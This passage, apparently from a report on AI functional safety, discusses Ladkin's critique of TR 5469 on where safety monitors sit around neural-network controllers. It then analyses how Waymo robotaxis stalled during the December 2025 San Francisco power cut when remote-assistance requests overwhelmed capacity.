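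Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that TR 5469 describes AI systems too narrowly. TR 5469 describes a model that stores knowledge and an algorithm that queries the model, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, which engineers can often check by existing methods. Ladkin contrasts this with a NASA experiment in which a neural network helped control an F-15 aircraft, so that a pilot could keep flying it normally after damage to its control surfaces. In that system, the controller contains the neural network and sends commands to the control surfaces. A wrong command can cause harm directly, so any safety function has to sit between the two.

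Ladkin also points out that TR 5469 never defines "algorithm", although its description depends on the term. One part of the criticism is weaker, because it relies on the difference between a prediction and a command, and TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output. But the point about position matters in practice, because a monitor that checks only the knowledge going into a controller can miss a dangerous command coming out of it.

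The safe state also depends on the situation. A retinal classifier can withhold its result and leave the photograph to a specialist. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A car can stop, but this can create a new hazard if it stops in a dangerous place or if many other cars stop at the same time.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that it affected nearly a third of the city. Several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing and blocked traffic.

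Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car occasionally asks a remote team to confirm that it is making the safest choice. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. But the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the responses. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then told its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

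By this account, the cars recognised the unusual condition, but the fallback ran out of capacity. Suppose a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five. If a power cut raises demand to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A team sized on the assumption that cars need help independently will be too small when one event affects them all.

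The company itself gave this explanation, and the failure rate over the 7,000 crossings can't be calculated without knowing how many cars got stuck. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which may have made remote help harder to reach when more cars needed it. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

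Waymo announced a software update to let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures. Fewer requests for confirmation would shorten the queue but also mean fewer checks on the cars' decisions. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after cars respond wrongly to a blackout, regulators should require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could darken the signals, cut the phone network and block the roads at once, and thousands of successful crossings at dark junctions would not test that combination.
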